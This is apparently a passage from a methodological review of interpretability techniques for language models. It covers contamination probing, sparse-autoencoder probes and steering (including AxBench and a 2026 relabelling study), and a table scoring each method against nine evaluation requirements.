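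The PIQA tests are the most informative, because the researchers who trained the model chose at random which questions to include in its training data. The only result that first looked significant came from questions repeated 7 times in training, not from those repeated 50 times, and it changed sign when the probe read only the start of each question. In simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two accuracy points between the first layer and the peak, so it could miss a smaller difference. The method has therefore not been shown to detect memory in a real model, but it did rule out two unreliable positive results on WikiMIA as evidence.

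### Sparse autoencoders

The features of sparse autoencoders often correspond to recognisable concepts, which could help a probe when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from adding autoencoder probes to ordinary ones. Ordinary logistic regression also did better on average than autoencoder probes when they flipped up to half of the training labels, and when they changed the language or wording of the test prompts in eight datasets.

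The usual defence of autoencoder probes is that they are easier to interpret, which accuracy doesn't measure. Some evidence supports this. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on one feature for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Reducing the probe from eight features to the most relevant one raised its AUC on altered text by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also reveal misleading cues and faulty labels. They don't rule out other uses for autoencoders, and cite earlier work in which autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier.

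*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model to write about them. Its examples are a language model's responses to instructions, some ordinary and some written to include a given concept. Mean-difference vectors were among the best methods for detection, and prompting was the best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

For steering, a judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the final score 0. A response that includes the concept therefore still scores 0 overall if it gets a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction.

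Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that *AxBench* used poorly labelled features and the same steering strength for all of them. They labelled the features of Gemma 2 autoencoders with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts:

1. For each feature, record the share of a post's tokens on which it is active.
2. Find how well a threshold on this share predicts each tag.
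3. Discard rare tags and features that seem to have little effect on the output, and keep the 50 best matches.
4. Choose a steering strength for each match from 20 values, and score it on instructions not used for that choice.

With these changes, the autoencoders came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting was still better. The researchers tuned the labelling procedure on one layer and seven forums and also tested it on another layer and four other forums, which guards against overfitting.

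This changes the result for steering, but not for probing. Poor labels and a shared steering strength had lowered the autoencoders' steering scores. The new result doesn't establish that autoencoders match LoRA on equal terms, because the procedure selects concepts that the autoencoder represents well, while the LoRA score comes from other concepts. The comparison with prompting is fairer, since both methods used the same concepts and instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting benefits from the model's training to follow instructions. Because the method now uses labelled posts, another natural comparison is with the mean-difference vector from the same posts.

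### Proposals against the requirements

In this table, "open" means that the study hasn't yet shown what the requirement asks for.

| Requirement | Diffusion geometry | MSA | Contamination probing | Autoencoder probes | Autoencoder steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question and invariances | Met | Met, with proofs | Met | Clear question; invariances not relevant | Clear question; invariances not relevant |
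| 2. Algebra | Partly: extra steps reweight CKA | Met: derives the link to Gaussian CKA | Met | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| 3. Known answers | Open | Partly: constructed surfaces without noise | Partly: simulations missed one source of error | Met: labelled tasks | Partly: a judge model scores the text |
| 4. Chance and repeatability | Open | Partly: compares seeds | Met after correcting for baseline noise | Met | Partly: repeated cross-validation |
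| 5. Equal treatment | Not met on ReSi | Met for the trained networks | Met | Met | Met for prompting, open for LoRA |
| 6. Plain covariates | Partly: models differ only in seed | Open: weight size | Met: text features | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| 7. Held-out prediction | Open: gains vanish on MNLI | Open | Tested, no reliable signal | Tested, no average gain | Partly: new layer and forums |
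| 8. Intervention | No causal claim | Open | Tested with planted questions, no reliable signal | No causal claim | Met: steering changes the output |
| 9. Plan | Open | Open | Met for the next experiments | Open | Open |
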